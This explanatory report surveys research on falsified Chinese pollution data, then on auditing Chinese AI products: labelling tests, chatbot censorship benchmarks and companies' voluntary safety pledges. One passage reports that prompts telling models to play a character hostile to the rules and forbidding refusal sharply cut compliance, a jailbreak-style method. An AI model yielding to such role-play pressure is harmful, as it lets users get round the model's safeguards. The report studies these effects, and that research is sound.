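Suppose a city reports 20 days with readings slightly above 150 and 20 slightly below. The break is ln(20/20), or zero. If officials lower ten of the readings above 150 by a few micrograms, the city reports 10 days above and 30 below, and the break is ln(10/30), or about −1.1. Ghanem and Zhang estimated the two frequencies from smoothed curves and tested whether the break was too large to be due to chance.

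The reported data showed a break at the blue-sky limit in 61 cities, or 55% of those tested, when chance alone would have produced about six. Beijing, Tianjin and Chongqing failed the test and Shanghai passed. Almost no breaks appeared at two arbitrary limits that carried no reward. Sulphur dioxide, which rarely kept a city from reporting a blue-sky day, showed a break in only 23% of cities. The breaks closely follow the incentive to report blue-sky days, which makes an innocent explanation hard to find.

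The published index would have been less suitable for the test. For some pollutants, its formula converts concentrations to index points at different rates above and below 100, so even unmanipulated data can show a break there. Ghanem and Zhang could avoid this problem only because a government monitoring centre gave them the underlying concentrations.

However, their test would miss a city that subtracted 50 micrograms from every reading, because this would shift the whole distribution without creating a break at the limit. The size of the test statistic also reflects confidence that a break exists, not the number of false days. *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China's Air Pollution* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) later estimated that between 4% and 16.8% of Beijing's reported blue-sky days each year were manipulated.

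To find out when cities cheated, Ghanem and Zhang paired neighbouring cities in the same province and compared their reports on days with the same visibility, wind, temperature and rain. The weather data came from Chinese stations whose staff had no stake in the pollution scores. In nine of the 13 pairs, the two cities' reports differed in some weather conditions, mostly on clear days with little wind. Residents would find it hardest to dispute a good report on a clear day. The comparison assumes that neighbouring cities with the same weather have the same air, which might not hold if, for example, one is closer to the sea.

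### The day the monitors went online

The next large study had an independent record of PM10, which Ghanem and Zhang lacked, and it could also measure cheating far from the limit. Until 2012, local environment bureaus collected the readings and passed them to Beijing, which did not validate them. Officials could leave out the worst hours, since a daily PM10 average required only 12 hours of data, or they could write down a lower number. The central government then had cities connect their monitors to a system that sent readings to Beijing and the public in real time. The PM10 instruments stayed the same, so any jump in a city's figures on the day it connected had to come from the reporting, unless the air had changed overnight.

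In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) collected the connection dates for 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported PM10 jumped by 35% after connection and stayed higher. An earlier version of the paper gives the increase as 35 micrograms per cubic metre, against an average of 99.5 after the change, so roughly a third of the pollution had been missing from the reports. Satellite measurements of how much sunlight the particles blocked did not change, and neither did readings at US consulates in five cities.

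The jump was larger, at 57 micrograms, in the 84 cities that connected exactly on the government's deadline. These cities had not picked a convenient date, whereas others might have tried to hide earlier underreporting by connecting in a season when pollution was falling anyway. Greenstone and colleagues also found that stricter requirements on the number of hours a station had to record could not explain the increase.

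Cheating varied widely between cities. Of the 74 with enough data for a separate estimate, 33 showed a statistically significant jump, and 12 had an estimated jump of more than 75 micrograms. The average jump across the 74 was 28.2 micrograms, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the published paper. Poorer cities and those with dirtier air under-reported more. Cities with more corruption convictions did not clearly under-report more, which suggests that the pressure to meet a target mattered more than officials' general honesty.

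After the change, the official figures stopped bunching below the limit and followed the satellite readings more closely. A foreign observer who dismissed all Chinese pollution data because of the earlier cheating would have ignored good evidence from 2013 onwards, at least for a few years.

The consulate monitors are useful mainly because they measured the air before and after the date. Comparing their pollution levels with those from government stations gives weaker evidence on its own. *Local Monitoring Stations Under-Report Air Pollution in China* reports statistically significant differences between consulate and local government stations in five cities, but some of the gap could come from where the stations were located.

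### Power plants under a stricter limit

Large Chinese polluters must also report on themselves, by running monitors in their chimneys and publishing the hourly readings online. A good chance to test these data came on 1 July 2014, the deadline for existing coal-fired power plants to meet new sulphur dioxide standards. The limit fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most of the country, and to 50 in the "key regions", mainly the crowded and polluted areas around Beijing, Shanghai and the Pearl River Delta.

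Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, compared the SO2 readings of 256 plants in four provinces with data from a NASA satellite. The satellite data come in squares a quarter of a degree (roughly 25 kilometres) wide, too large to isolate one chimney. The team averaged the satellite data within 35 kilometres of each plant and used only the 16% of plants that accounted for at least half of the generating capacity in that circle. Most Chinese power plants are in industrial areas where a satellite can't tell one polluter from another, so this method can't directly check their readings.

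The table shows the change after the deadline at the isolated plants. The paper gives logarithmic estimates, which overstate large falls, so the table shows them as ordinary percentages. For example, the paper's 51% for key regions is a drop of 40%.

| Region | New limit (mg/m³) | Change in plants' own readings | Change in satellite readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other regions | 200 | −28% | −19% |
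| Key regions | 50 | −40% | No change |

Where the limit was moderate, both the plants' reports and the satellite data showed a large fall in pollution. When the team included only plants with at least 70% of nearby capacity, to exclude more of the neighbours' pollution, the two sources showed almost the same fall, about 24%. Where the limit was toughest, the plants reported the largest fall, but the satellite data showed none.

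Falsified data could explain the gap. In the key regions, plants' reported compliance improved substantially after periods of missing data, which lasted 19 days on average, while plants elsewhere showed no such pattern. At the time, the penalty for falsifying data was lower than the penalty for exceeding the limit, so a manager who could not afford new equipment might have been better off falsifying the data. But the plants could also have moved production to dirtier units that had no monitor, in which case the published numbers would all be true. Karplus and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations, but they ruled out a rise in pollution from other monitored factories nearby.

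The evidence from the key regions is also weaker than the headline result suggests. It comes from 190 monthly observations, or about seven or eight plants at the sample's average of 26 months each. The satellite estimate is consistent with anything from a 17% fall to a 22% rise. Some real improvement is possible, but the 40% fall that the plants reported is very unlikely.

Plants in the key regions also reported results the government did not want to hear. By their own readings, they met the limit all the time until it became stricter, and then in only about half of all hours. A dataset can therefore contain both false improvements and honest reports of failure.

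### Changing the enforcement itself

These comparisons show whether polluters obeyed, but not how much enforcement affected their behavior. To measure that, researchers need enforcement to vary for reasons unrelated to the polluters. They can vary it themselves in a field experiment, or find a case where a government rule happened to vary it, which economists call a natural experiment.

Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues ran a nationwide field experiment in China (*Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, 2024). The hourly readings of 24,620 major polluters are public, and in 2019 more than a third of these plants broke a pollution standard. The team randomly assigned the plants to a control group or to one of several complaint groups. Over eight months, volunteers acted on nearly 3,000 violations by plants in the complaint groups. Depending on the group, they contacted the regulator or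 the company privately, or posted a complaint to the regulator on Weibo, a Chinese social network.

Public complaints cut violations by more than 60% compared with the control group and reduced the concentration of sulphur dioxide in the plants' emissions by 12.2%. Private complaints with almost the same wording had much less effect. In the 2022 working version of the paper, Buntaine and colleagues also report that when they added ten "likes" and "shares" to some posts, which would otherwise have attracted fewer than one, regulators became 40% more likely to reply and nearly 65% more likely to inspect the site.

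The regulators could already see every one of these violations in their own data, in real time, but they often did nothing until the public was watching. The published version suggests that public complaints shifted officials' attention from helping the economy grow to preventing unrest over pollution. A researcher who knew only that the government had installed monitors in thousands of plants would have greatly overestimated the plants' risk of punishment.

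Complaints about some plants could also have led busy officials to neglect others. To test this, the team placed 95% of plants in complaint groups in some cities and 70% in others. Plants in the control group did not pollute more in the cities with more complaints, and sulphur dioxide in the surrounding air was 3.5% lower there, although that estimate is only weakly statistically significant. The air measurement is still a useful check because the main results come from the plants' own monitors, the same kind of data that looked doubtful in the key regions. The team found no sign that the complaints led companies to manipulate their monitors.

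*Informed Enforcement* (Axbard and Deng, 2024) uses a natural experiment from 2015, when the central government put 552 air monitors in 177 cities that had never had one. National rules set the number of monitors by a city's population and area, so cities just above a cut-off received more than very similar cities just below it. Axbard and Deng matched the monitors with more than 55,000 local enforcement records.

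Companies within 10 kilometres of a new air pollution monitor became 60% more likely to face enforcement than companies farther away in the same city. Enforcement of rules on water and solid waste, which the monitors don't measure, did not change. Each extra monitor raised enforcement across the whole city by about 20% and lowered satellite-measured pollution by about 3%. The effect appeared only where the mayor was young enough to hope for promotion.

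In this case, the increase in recorded penalties reflected stricter enforcement. If cities had only published more of their penalties, the satellite readings would not have fallen. No comparable check exists for the CAC's penalty counts.

The study also shows that officials concentrate on what their superiors can measure, so monitor readings probably overstate the improvement in the rest of the city. Axbard and Deng avoided this error by using satellite data for each whole city. Pollution fell citywide, so companies or officials probably had not merely moved it away from the monitors, although some of it may have moved.

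### After the inspectors leave

In 2016 and 2017 the central government sent inspection teams to one group of cities after another, for about a month each. This let researchers fairly compare cities that had inspectors with cities still waiting for them. Karplus and Wu (2020), in *Crackdowns in Hierarchies*, found that sulphur dioxide at coal power plants fell by 25% to 27% on average during the visits and rose again afterwards. It rose again soonest at plants owned by the central government, perhaps because local officials had little power over them.

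Concentrations returned fully to their earlier levels, according to Karplus and Wu's research brief on the study. The teams took complaints from citizens, but that did not make the gains last longer. Someone who measured pollution only during an inspection would have seen real compliance and drawn the wrong conclusion about the rest of the year.

*Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?* (Feng, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) is more favourable. It found that the first round of central inspections had a lasting effect on air in the inspected provinces, mainly on PM10 and sulphur dioxide. Both results could be right, because city air depends on much more than coal plants, and officials may have closed small workshops for good while the plants went back to normal. The plant data are more direct evidence of whether a company keeps obeying once the pressure ends.

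Inspectors might have a longer-lasting effect if they could monitor plants remotely. Douglas Almond and Shuang Zhang, who co-wrote the power plant study, are testing this idea with 297 firms, according to J-PAL's *Environmental inspections for pollution regulation enforcement in China*. They are studying whether sending firms' hourly emissions data to central inspectors changes which firms get inspected and how much firms pollute.

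### Capturing the monitors

Automation made cheating harder but did not end it. Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017) reports that police arrested five environmental officials in Xi'an for sabotage that included stuffing cotton yarn into air monitors. It also describes a small industry of consultants who falsified emissions data for companies. In December 2016, China's top court and prosecutors made tampering with monitoring equipment a crime.

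By then the central government had taken the monitors out of local control. From 2016 it paid six private firms to run nearly all of the national stations. Axbard and Deng found that official readings matched satellite data better under the new operators, and that each monitor had a larger effect on enforcement and pollution.

Newer evidence is less reassuring. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, examined other contracts that cities awarded to the six firms between 2015 and 2018. After the reform, a city became 16.6 percentage points more likely to hire the firm that ran its monitors, from a base of 12.5%. Once a city had signed such a contract, its stations reported less pollution, but satellite readings stayed the same. Air pollution penalties also fell for companies within 15 kilometres of a station, compared with companies 30 to 45 kilometres away. Only cities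 whose leaders were still eligible for promotion gave more business to their monitoring firms.

The team roughly estimates that this collusion undid 65% to 130% of the reform's improvement in pollution in the affected cities. Those cities were already more polluted than others, so the figure shouldn't be applied to the whole country. But the collusion means that an independent operator inside China is no substitute for a measurement that local officials can't influence.

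Fisman and colleagues also warn that some of the most detailed pollution maps combine satellite images with readings from Chinese ground stations. A researcher who checked the official readings against such a map would partly be checking them against themselves and would overestimate their accuracy.

### When the official figures are worth using

Chinese data were informative surprisingly often when checked this way. Ghanem and Zhang found no break in PM10 at the limit in 50 of the cities they tested. The power plants' readings agreed with satellite measurements wherever the new standard was moderate. Errors appeared mostly where an official or manager had a lot to gain from a better number and little chance of achieving it honestly. Outsiders can therefore judge unchecked data by asking who produced the figure and what would have happened to them if it had been worse.

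These cases are of limited use for comparison with other fields because the people who cheated were mostly local officials and companies deceiving the central government. The central government wanted accurate figures, paid for the automated network and let foreign-based researchers use confidential data. If it wanted to hide a failure itself, as it might under an agreement with a rival state, outsiders could expect less help and perhaps better-coordinated falsification.

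The research also needed three conditions that other fields often lack. The first was a measurable quantity with a legal limit in the same unit, so researchers could identify a violation by comparing two numbers. The second was a sensor that the Chinese state did not control, such as NASA's satellites or the consulate monitors. The third was a dated change, such as the July 2014 deadline or the day a city's monitors went online, which let researchers separate misreporting from ordinary differences between two instruments.

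Sulphur dioxide meets the conditions unusually well because it escapes the factory and stays in the air only briefly, so a reading mostly reflects recent emissions nearby. Some banned gases spread much farther, so foreign stations could detect CFC-11, an ozone-depleting gas, coming from eastern China. AI services partly meet the conditions. The labelling rules have a precise starting date, and outsiders can count labels or test chatbots themselves, which is the closest equivalent to a sensor. Outsiders have nothing to measure when a company uses a model only on its own premises.

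## Testing AI products for compliance

Outsiders can test a video app or a chatbot by using it and recording what it does, much as researchers use satellites to measure a power plant's sulphur dioxide without the plant's help. These tests require no leaked documents or cooperative employees, and anyone who doubts a result can repeat the test. They measure compliance directly, but researchers can only infer from them how strictly officials enforce the rules.

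### From a rule to a rate

A tester chooses a rule whose effects users can see, draws a sample, records whether each item complies, and later repeats the test the same way.

The labelling rules suit this method best because they set measurable requirements. The mandatory standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), appeared on 28 February 2025 and took effect on 1 September. According to ChinaTalk's *Seedance, Kling and the Chinese AI Video Ecosystem*, the standard requires a text label on images that measures at least 5% of the shortest side, a label at the start of each video, and either a spoken label on audio at 120 to 160 words a minute or a Morse-code tone. A tester can check these requirements with simple measurements, which would not work for a requirement to uphold "core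 socialist values".

A clip can lawfully leave an AI generator without a visible label, but not without a hidden marker. Zilan Qian's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* explains that AI services must put a hidden marker in every file but a visible label only on content that might mislead the public. Users may also ask for a copy without the visible label. The service may agree if it spells out the user's duties and keeps a log for at least six months, and the user must then declare that the content is AI-generated when posting it. A good code sheet therefore records the visible label, the hidden marker and who added each.

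Suppose a tester collects 200 AI-made videos at random from a platform and finds 60 without a label. The rate is 30%, and the margin of error from chance is:

**margin = 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ sample size)**

The margin of error here is 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 200), or about 6 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 24% and 36%. Halving the margin takes four times as many videos. If a second sample of 200 three months later gave 25%, the tester could not claim an improvement, because the 5-point drop is smaller than the margin of error on the difference between the two samples, which is about 9 points.

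The formula covers only chance, and coding mistakes can matter more. If 20 of the 60 unlabelled videos were really filmed by people, the share of AI videos without labels would be 40 out of 180, or 22%. Coders may also miss convincing fakes, more often when they are unlabelled, because a label identifies a video as AI-made. If they instead missed 50 unlabelled AI videos, the share would be 110 out of 250, or 44%. Both results fall outside the 6-point margin.

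### A systematic audit, but not of Chinese platforms

There seems to be no published audit of this kind for Douyin, Rednote or WeChat. The best model is a European study, *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), which examined Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The researchers collected 10,722 posts by keyword search, and three of them hand-coded a random 500. Of these, 400 came from searches for words such as "flood" and "war". Those 400 included 43 deepfakes, only 14 of which (33%) carried a platform label. By the formula above, the margin of error on that percentage is 14 points.

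The share of posts with an AI label depended heavily on the search keyword. On Instagram, 74% of posts from searches such as "madewithai" had a label, compared with 19% of posts from the other searches. A tester who searched Rednote only for the Chinese equivalent of "AI video" would probably find high compliance, because people who advertise their use of AI have little reason to hide it. Rijsbosch and colleagues also found that coders can miss signs of AI, since five posts in which the coders had seen no clear sign of it carried a platform's AI label.

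An upload test avoids that problem because the tester knows where each file came from. On 21 September 2026 the team made 17 images and videos with ten AI tools, posted them on the four platforms from empty accounts and checked for labels 24 hours later. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%, even though 15 of the 17 files carried machine-readable signs of AI. They labelled five of seven uploads from ByteDance's CapCut but only one of seven from Kuaishou's video generator, Kling.

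Results from repeated tests of this kind can be hard to compare. IPTC, a standards body for news media, reports that when the publication Indicator ran a similar test in March 2026, YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. In September YouTube did not label the one OpenAI video that Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded. YouTube may have got worse at labelling, or the files may have differed. Testers who want to measure a trend should use the same tools, prompts and upload settings each time, and track new tools as a separate series.

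Anyone with the right accounts could run the same test in China by uploading files from Chinese generators to Chinese platforms. Getting accounts is the main obstacle, because many Chinese services require a mainland phone number, which is linked to an identity card. A foreign tester may have to rely on residents, or end up testing a version that Chinese users never see.

### Labels on Chinese platforms

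What exists for China is a set of careful observations. Qian compared three ByteDance products, which handle watermarks in three ways:

- Dramart, a service for making short AI dramas, offers a version without the watermark and explains the user's legal duties alongside it.
- Dreamina gives free users a watermark and sells its removal to paying subscribers.
- Seedance 2.0, in its overseas version, leaves the watermark off by default, and people in China can reach it through a VPN.

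Dramart and Dreamina differ even though both must follow the same Chinese rules, which do not apply to the overseas Seedance. A test of Dramart alone would have made ByteDance look more diligent than it is. Of the three, the CAC's April action over missing labels named only Dreamina. Invezz's *China flags ByteDance platforms over AI content labelling violations* (2026) lists it under its Chinese name, Jimeng. The fee for removing watermarks cannot have been the whole reason, since the rules do not forbid charging for removal.

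ChinaTalk found unlabelled AI videos on Rednote in February 2026, and Qian still found them there and on WeChat in June. ChinaTalk's account identifies two problems that partly explain this. Clips from foreign generators such as OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo are popular in China but lack the metadata that Chinese platforms look for. Other clips mix real and artificial footage, such as a genuine hillside under clouds that morph unnaturally, and it is unclear whether they need a label. Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026), also from February, describes a guesthouse owner in Lanzhou whose unlabelled AI video of a "new Maybach" led old friends to call asking for loans. He thought nobody would have believed it a month later, once the rules were in force, but the unlabelled clips that remained online suggest he was too confident.

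Platforms also label human-made work as AI-generated. Rednote and Weibo users complain that software flags text they wrote themselves, and digital artists have begun livestreaming their work to prove that they drew it. Jiemian's *China enforces AI labeling rules as deepfakes proliferate* reports that platforms have throttled or removed original paintings, articles and videos after mistaking them for AI. A test should therefore include a sample of human-made posts, because otherwise a platform that labeled every video as AI would get a perfect score. Detectors also do worse when AI has altered only part of a picture. According to Qian, commercial detectors that scored 91% on fully artificial images scored 55% on these.

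Besides the 800,000 AI-run accounts already mentioned, Rednote says it dealt with nearly 150,000 fake AI-generated posts between January and April 2026. But these are the company's own counts, and they have the same weakness as official removal totals.

Qian and ChinaTalk looked at what the platforms showed them, and a recommendation system shows more AI videos to someone who keeps watching them. Their observations are good evidence that unlabelled content was easy to find in February and June, but they can't show whether it made up 5% or 50% of AI content, or whether its share fell between the two dates.

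### Do chatbots follow the content rules?

Content is harder to assess than labels, because someone has to decide whether an answer breaks the law. Cui, Fang and colleagues automated that decision in *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (2026). They asked 20 models 2,303 questions in Chinese. They took 2,100 of the questions from the public test set by Fudan University and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, and wrote the other 203, on China's constitution, with help from legal scholars. Three AI models from different companies judged every answer by majority vote. Legal experts corrected a sample of disputed verdicts, and the team gave the judging models those corrections as guidance.

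To check the AI judges, three legal experts assessed the answers to 249 questions themselves. The reported rates imply that the experts found 22 answers non-compliant, and that the AI judges caught 21 of them and wrongly flagged two others. Because violations were rare, a single AI judge without guidance agreed with the experts 94% of the time even though it caught only 13 of the 22. The experts also disagreed with each other on some answers. Their agreement score was 0.61, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

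The table shows the ten models for which Cui and colleagues list individual compliance rates.

| Chinese model | Compliance | Foreign model | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 98.0% | Claude 4.5 | 98.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 96.8% | GPT-5.1 | 95.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 91.6% | Gemma 2 27B | 89.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 86.4% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.2% |
| Yi 34B | 73.2% | Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% |

The two columns average 89.2% and 88.6%. Some of the low scores are due to the models' age. Yi 34B, for example, came out before the February 2024 security requirements existed. Five of the 11 foreign models in the study met its compliance threshold, although their developers had not built them to pass a Chinese filing.

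The results by category are more informative. Chinese models did better in all six, with the widest margin on the constitution and socialist core values and the narrowest on commercial violations. A high score on fraud is weak evidence of the effect of Chinese regulation, because careful developers everywhere train their models not to help with it. Chinese rules should have a clearer effect on the political categories, and the gap is widest there.

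In a separate test, which evidently covered a different mix of models, Chinese models complied 97% of the time and foreign models 89%. The gap widened when prompts told the models to play a character hostile to the rules and forbade them to refuse. Compliance then fell to 91% for Chinese models and 61% for foreign ones.

With 2,303 questions, chance adds a margin of less than 2 points to any of these scores. Two other problems matter more. Developers may have trained their models on the Fudan questions. A refusal can also count as compliance, so a model that declined every awkward question would score well. A fair test would also include harmless questions, to show whether a model refuses too much.

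*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) tested nine models on 145 questions about Chinese politics, using 100 separate conversations for most models. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No foreign model refused more than 2.8% of the time. Counting only refusals would miss part of the difference, since 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, against 6% to 10% for the foreign models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist. Some of these errors may be ordinary mistakes by models trained on little material about the subject.

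Pan and Xu then tested other explanations for the gap in refusals. If Chinese training data were the cause, the gap should depend mainly on the language of the question. Models refused more in Chinese than in English, but the difference between Chinese and foreign models was much larger. If Chinese models were simply weaker or more cautious, they should also have refused more of the 30 less sensitive questions, but on those the gap mostly closed. Pan and Xu still make no causal claim, because they compared models at one time and did not observe a rule changing a company's behaviour.

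Foreign models are also an imperfect baseline. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Chinese government positions appear in the training data of models everywhere, according to Pan and Xu. The gap between Chinese and foreign models therefore understates the Chinese state's total influence on chatbots, though not necessarily the influence of its AI rules.

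### Hosted apps and downloadable models

A Chinese company can restrict a chatbot through the model itself or through filters around it. Downloaded weights come without the filters, so the app and the weights need separate tests. The generative AI measures apply to services for the public in China, so compliance tests should use the app.

*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined the filters on five hosted chatbots. In March 2025 the researchers asked each chatbot 80 sensitive questions in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, five times in each language, and read the traffic between the service and the browser. Of the 240 versions of the questions, Baidu's chatbot blocked 186 at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14. Some filters blocked the question before it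 reached the model. Others blocked the response after a web search or while the answer was appearing. When asked who leads China, Qwen sent a full answer naming Xi Jinping to the browser, then replaced it on screen with an error message.

Blocks on questions were almost perfectly consistent, but of the 349 questions that had an answer blocked at least once, only 29 had one blocked in all five attempts. A tester who asked each question once would have missed many of these blocks. Doubao's low count doesn't show that it answered freely, because Ablove and colleagues counted only blocks by filters outside the model. The model itself could still have declined to answer or given the official line.

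A model's weights can also contain restrictions. For *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) ran DeepSeek's R1 on their own machines and collected about 10,000 English prompts that it would not answer properly, though three American models raised no safety objection to them. R1 gave a stock answer in favour of the Chinese government in 97% of cases and refused in the rest. The team kept only prompts that triggered this behaviour, so the figures don't show how often R1 censors its answers. Screening prompts with the American models avoids the common problem of mistaking ordinary safety refusals for censorship. The team found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of an earlier collection of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese topics, mostly because the requests were harmful in any country.

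The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the weights of Kimi K2 Thinking were as heavily censored as R1's in Chinese but relatively open in English, Spanish and Arabic. In a separate test, the hosted version of Kimi from March 2025 blocked 46% of questions in English and 49% in Simplified Chinese, so its filters treated the two languages almost alike. The tests used different models and questions, but together they suggest that testing a model's weights, especially in English, may not show how heavily its domestic service is censored.

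Researchers disagree about whether censorship persists when others build on Chinese weights. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, warned that restrictions in the model's weights could pass unnoticed into other products. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers struggled to remove the official line from Chinese models. But *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a model derived from one of DeepSeek's that acknowledged the internment of Uyghurs, which the original had denied. The outcome probably depends on how developers adapt the model, so a product built on Chinese weights is poor evidence of how the original company behaves in China.

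### Separating the rule from other causes

Even a reliably measured rise in compliance doesn't show that a rule caused it. Compliance can also rise because AI tools improve, users complain or competitors add features. Testers can allow for such changes by comparing a company's Chinese product with its overseas version, which the Chinese rule doesn't cover. ByteDance, for example, runs Douyin in China and TikTok abroad, and Jianying in China and CapCut abroad.

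In this invented example, a tester measures the share of AI-made videos with a label before and after a Chinese rule takes effect.

| Version | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 40% | 85% | +45 points |
| Overseas | 35% | 45% | +10 points |

The overseas version improved by 10 points without the rule. If the domestic version would also have improved by 10 points without it, the rule may account for about 35 points of its 45-point improvement. With 200 videos in each of the four samples, that estimate has a margin of error of about 13 points from chance alone, so an effect of anywhere from 22 to 48 points is plausible.

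This estimate assumes that domestic and overseas labelling would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Testers can check that assumption by measuring both several times before the rule takes effect. If domestic labelling had already been gaining on overseas labelling by 5 points a month, and the two measurements were four months apart, 20 of the 35 points would have come without the rule.

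The Chinese rule may also affect the overseas version. If engineers reuse the new labelling code abroad, some of the 10 points are due to the rule, and the estimate is too low. If a company moves its watermark-free output to the overseas version, labelling there falls because of the rule, and the estimate is too high. Foreign laws affect overseas labelling too. The EU's duties to mark AI content began to apply on 2 August 2026, so a European version is not a clean comparison after that date.

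China's labelling rules took effect in September 2025, but companies had six months' notice, and the CAC was already pressing platforms on labels in a campaign that spring. A baseline sample from August 2025 would therefore include some of the rules' effect. Testers can't easily rebuild an earlier baseline from old posts, because platforms may have added labels to them since.

Testers could also compare labelling before and after a later change. In May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China mandates content labeling for short videos* (2026), the CAC told platforms to make uploaders choose a label before publishing a short video. But the national campaign on AI applications had begun two weeks earlier, so either could have caused a jump in labelling that month.

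Pan and Xu tested a version of ChatGLM that predates the generative AI measures of August 2023, which is the closest thing to a "before" measurement for chatbots. It refused far less often than the three later Chinese models, while foreign models hardly changed. This is consistent with the measures having increased censorship, but ChatGLM is only one model, its developer has academic roots, and the comparison is between different products. CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, puts the Chinese refusal rates in this study at 30% to 60%, a range that leaves out ChatGLM, the most useful case for judging the measures.

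### From compliance to enforcement

Even if the 35 points were certain, they would show that the rule changed behaviour, but not that officials were likely to catch and punish a company that ignored it. Companies may obey a new rule because their lawyers insist or an investor asks.

Companies would do some of what the rules require even if there were no rules. Qian argues that Rednote (Xiaohongshu) goes beyond what the state demands because automated accounts threaten the human contact that its users come for. In February 2026 Rednote announced limits on the reach of unlabelled AI posts. Yicai Global's *Xiaohongshu to Limit Reach of Unlabeled AI Posts After Seedance 2.0 Backlash* links the decision to users' anger over lifelike videos of public figures, but the CAC had announced action against 13,420 accounts the day before, which could also have been the reason.

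Bad behaviour can also have technical causes. A screenshot or a change of file format can remove the hidden marker, and sellers on the shopping site Taobao offer to remove visible ones. Detectors can lose up to 40 points of accuracy on images from unfamiliar models, so a platform could miss many AI videos even under constant pressure from the CAC. Qian points out that the Chinese standard sets no minimum detection rate, so even a precise measurement of what a platform missed would not show whether it had broken the rule.

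Testers could learn more about enforcement by testing the same products before and after a known enforcement action. If someone had generated 50 clips a week with Jianying, Dreamina and their competitors from January 2026, the results would show whether ByteDance's labels improved after the CAC's notice of 28 April and whether any improvement lasted until autumn. If competitors' labels also improved, that would suggest the notice had a deterrent effect, although the campaign that began two days later could also explain the change. Nobody seems to have published such a series.

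Product tests could also help researchers estimate the total number of violations, which penalty records don't include. For example, if a random sample showed that 30% of AI videos had no label, researchers could multiply that share by an estimate of how many AI videos people post, then work out roughly what share of violations the CAC's campaigns removed.

Outsiders can't check compliance with many of the rules by using an app. They can't see whether its developer obtained training data lawfully, whether a face-editing tool had the consent of the person shown, or whether a company kept its logs of unlabelled output. They also can't test models that companies use only internally. They can test released models for dangerous capabilities, but those tests are relevant mainly to the voluntary commitments. Testing a chatbot's answers also doesn't reveal whether its server is secure. One company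 in the CAC's September cases had left a weak password in place since 2020.

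## Checking Chinese companies' voluntary safety commitments

Chinese AI companies' safety pledges are voluntary, so outsiders have no penalties or filing lists to examine. They have to check whether the companies keep their pledges, and much of the promised work happens inside the companies.

### What the companies signed

The main text is the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), a set of six commitments that 17 companies signed in December 2024.

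| Commitment | What the company promises | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| I. Organisation | A leader and a team for safety, risk "baselines" that the company sets itself, and safety measures for open-source releases | Published policies; how the company handles a release |
| II. Testing | Red-teaming (simulated attacks by experts) before each release or update | Published results; indirectly, how the released model behaves |
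| III. Data | Encryption, access controls and detection of poisoned training data | Almost nothing, unless data leak |
| IV. Infrastructure | Regular security tests and a plan for incidents | Almost nothing, unless an attack becomes public |
| V. Transparency | Disclosure of safety measures and of each model's capabilities, limits and risks | The documents that accompany a model |
| VI. Research | Study of risks in new applications such as AI agents, with results shared publicly | Publications |

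The signatories include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Ant Group and ByteDance, which signed through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. The model developers DeepSeek, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI also signed, as did China Mobile and the AI subsidiary of China Telecom. The other five are iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii, Fourth Paradigm and the security company 360. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, did not sign.

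The commitments are mostly to follow procedures. A company that red-teams a model, finds serious faults and releases it anyway has kept the second commitment, because the text sets no result that a model must reach. That commitment lists industry, education, healthcare, finance and law as fields for testing, so a company could keep it without checking whether its model can help someone design a pathogen. Only the sixth commitment comes close to addressing the loss of human control, by mentioning "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots.

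Zhipu had already signed a stricter pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. It was the only Chinese company to join, according to Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*. The organisers had approached other Chinese companies. Signatories agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, each company was to set out which risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to them. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy the model.

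Singer found that the Chinese and Seoul texts share some identical language and both include commitments to red-teaming and transparency. The Chinese text goes further on data, infrastructure and open-source releases, but it has no red lines. He suggests that Beijing may have considered red lines too restrictive at a time when it wanted AI to boost the economy.

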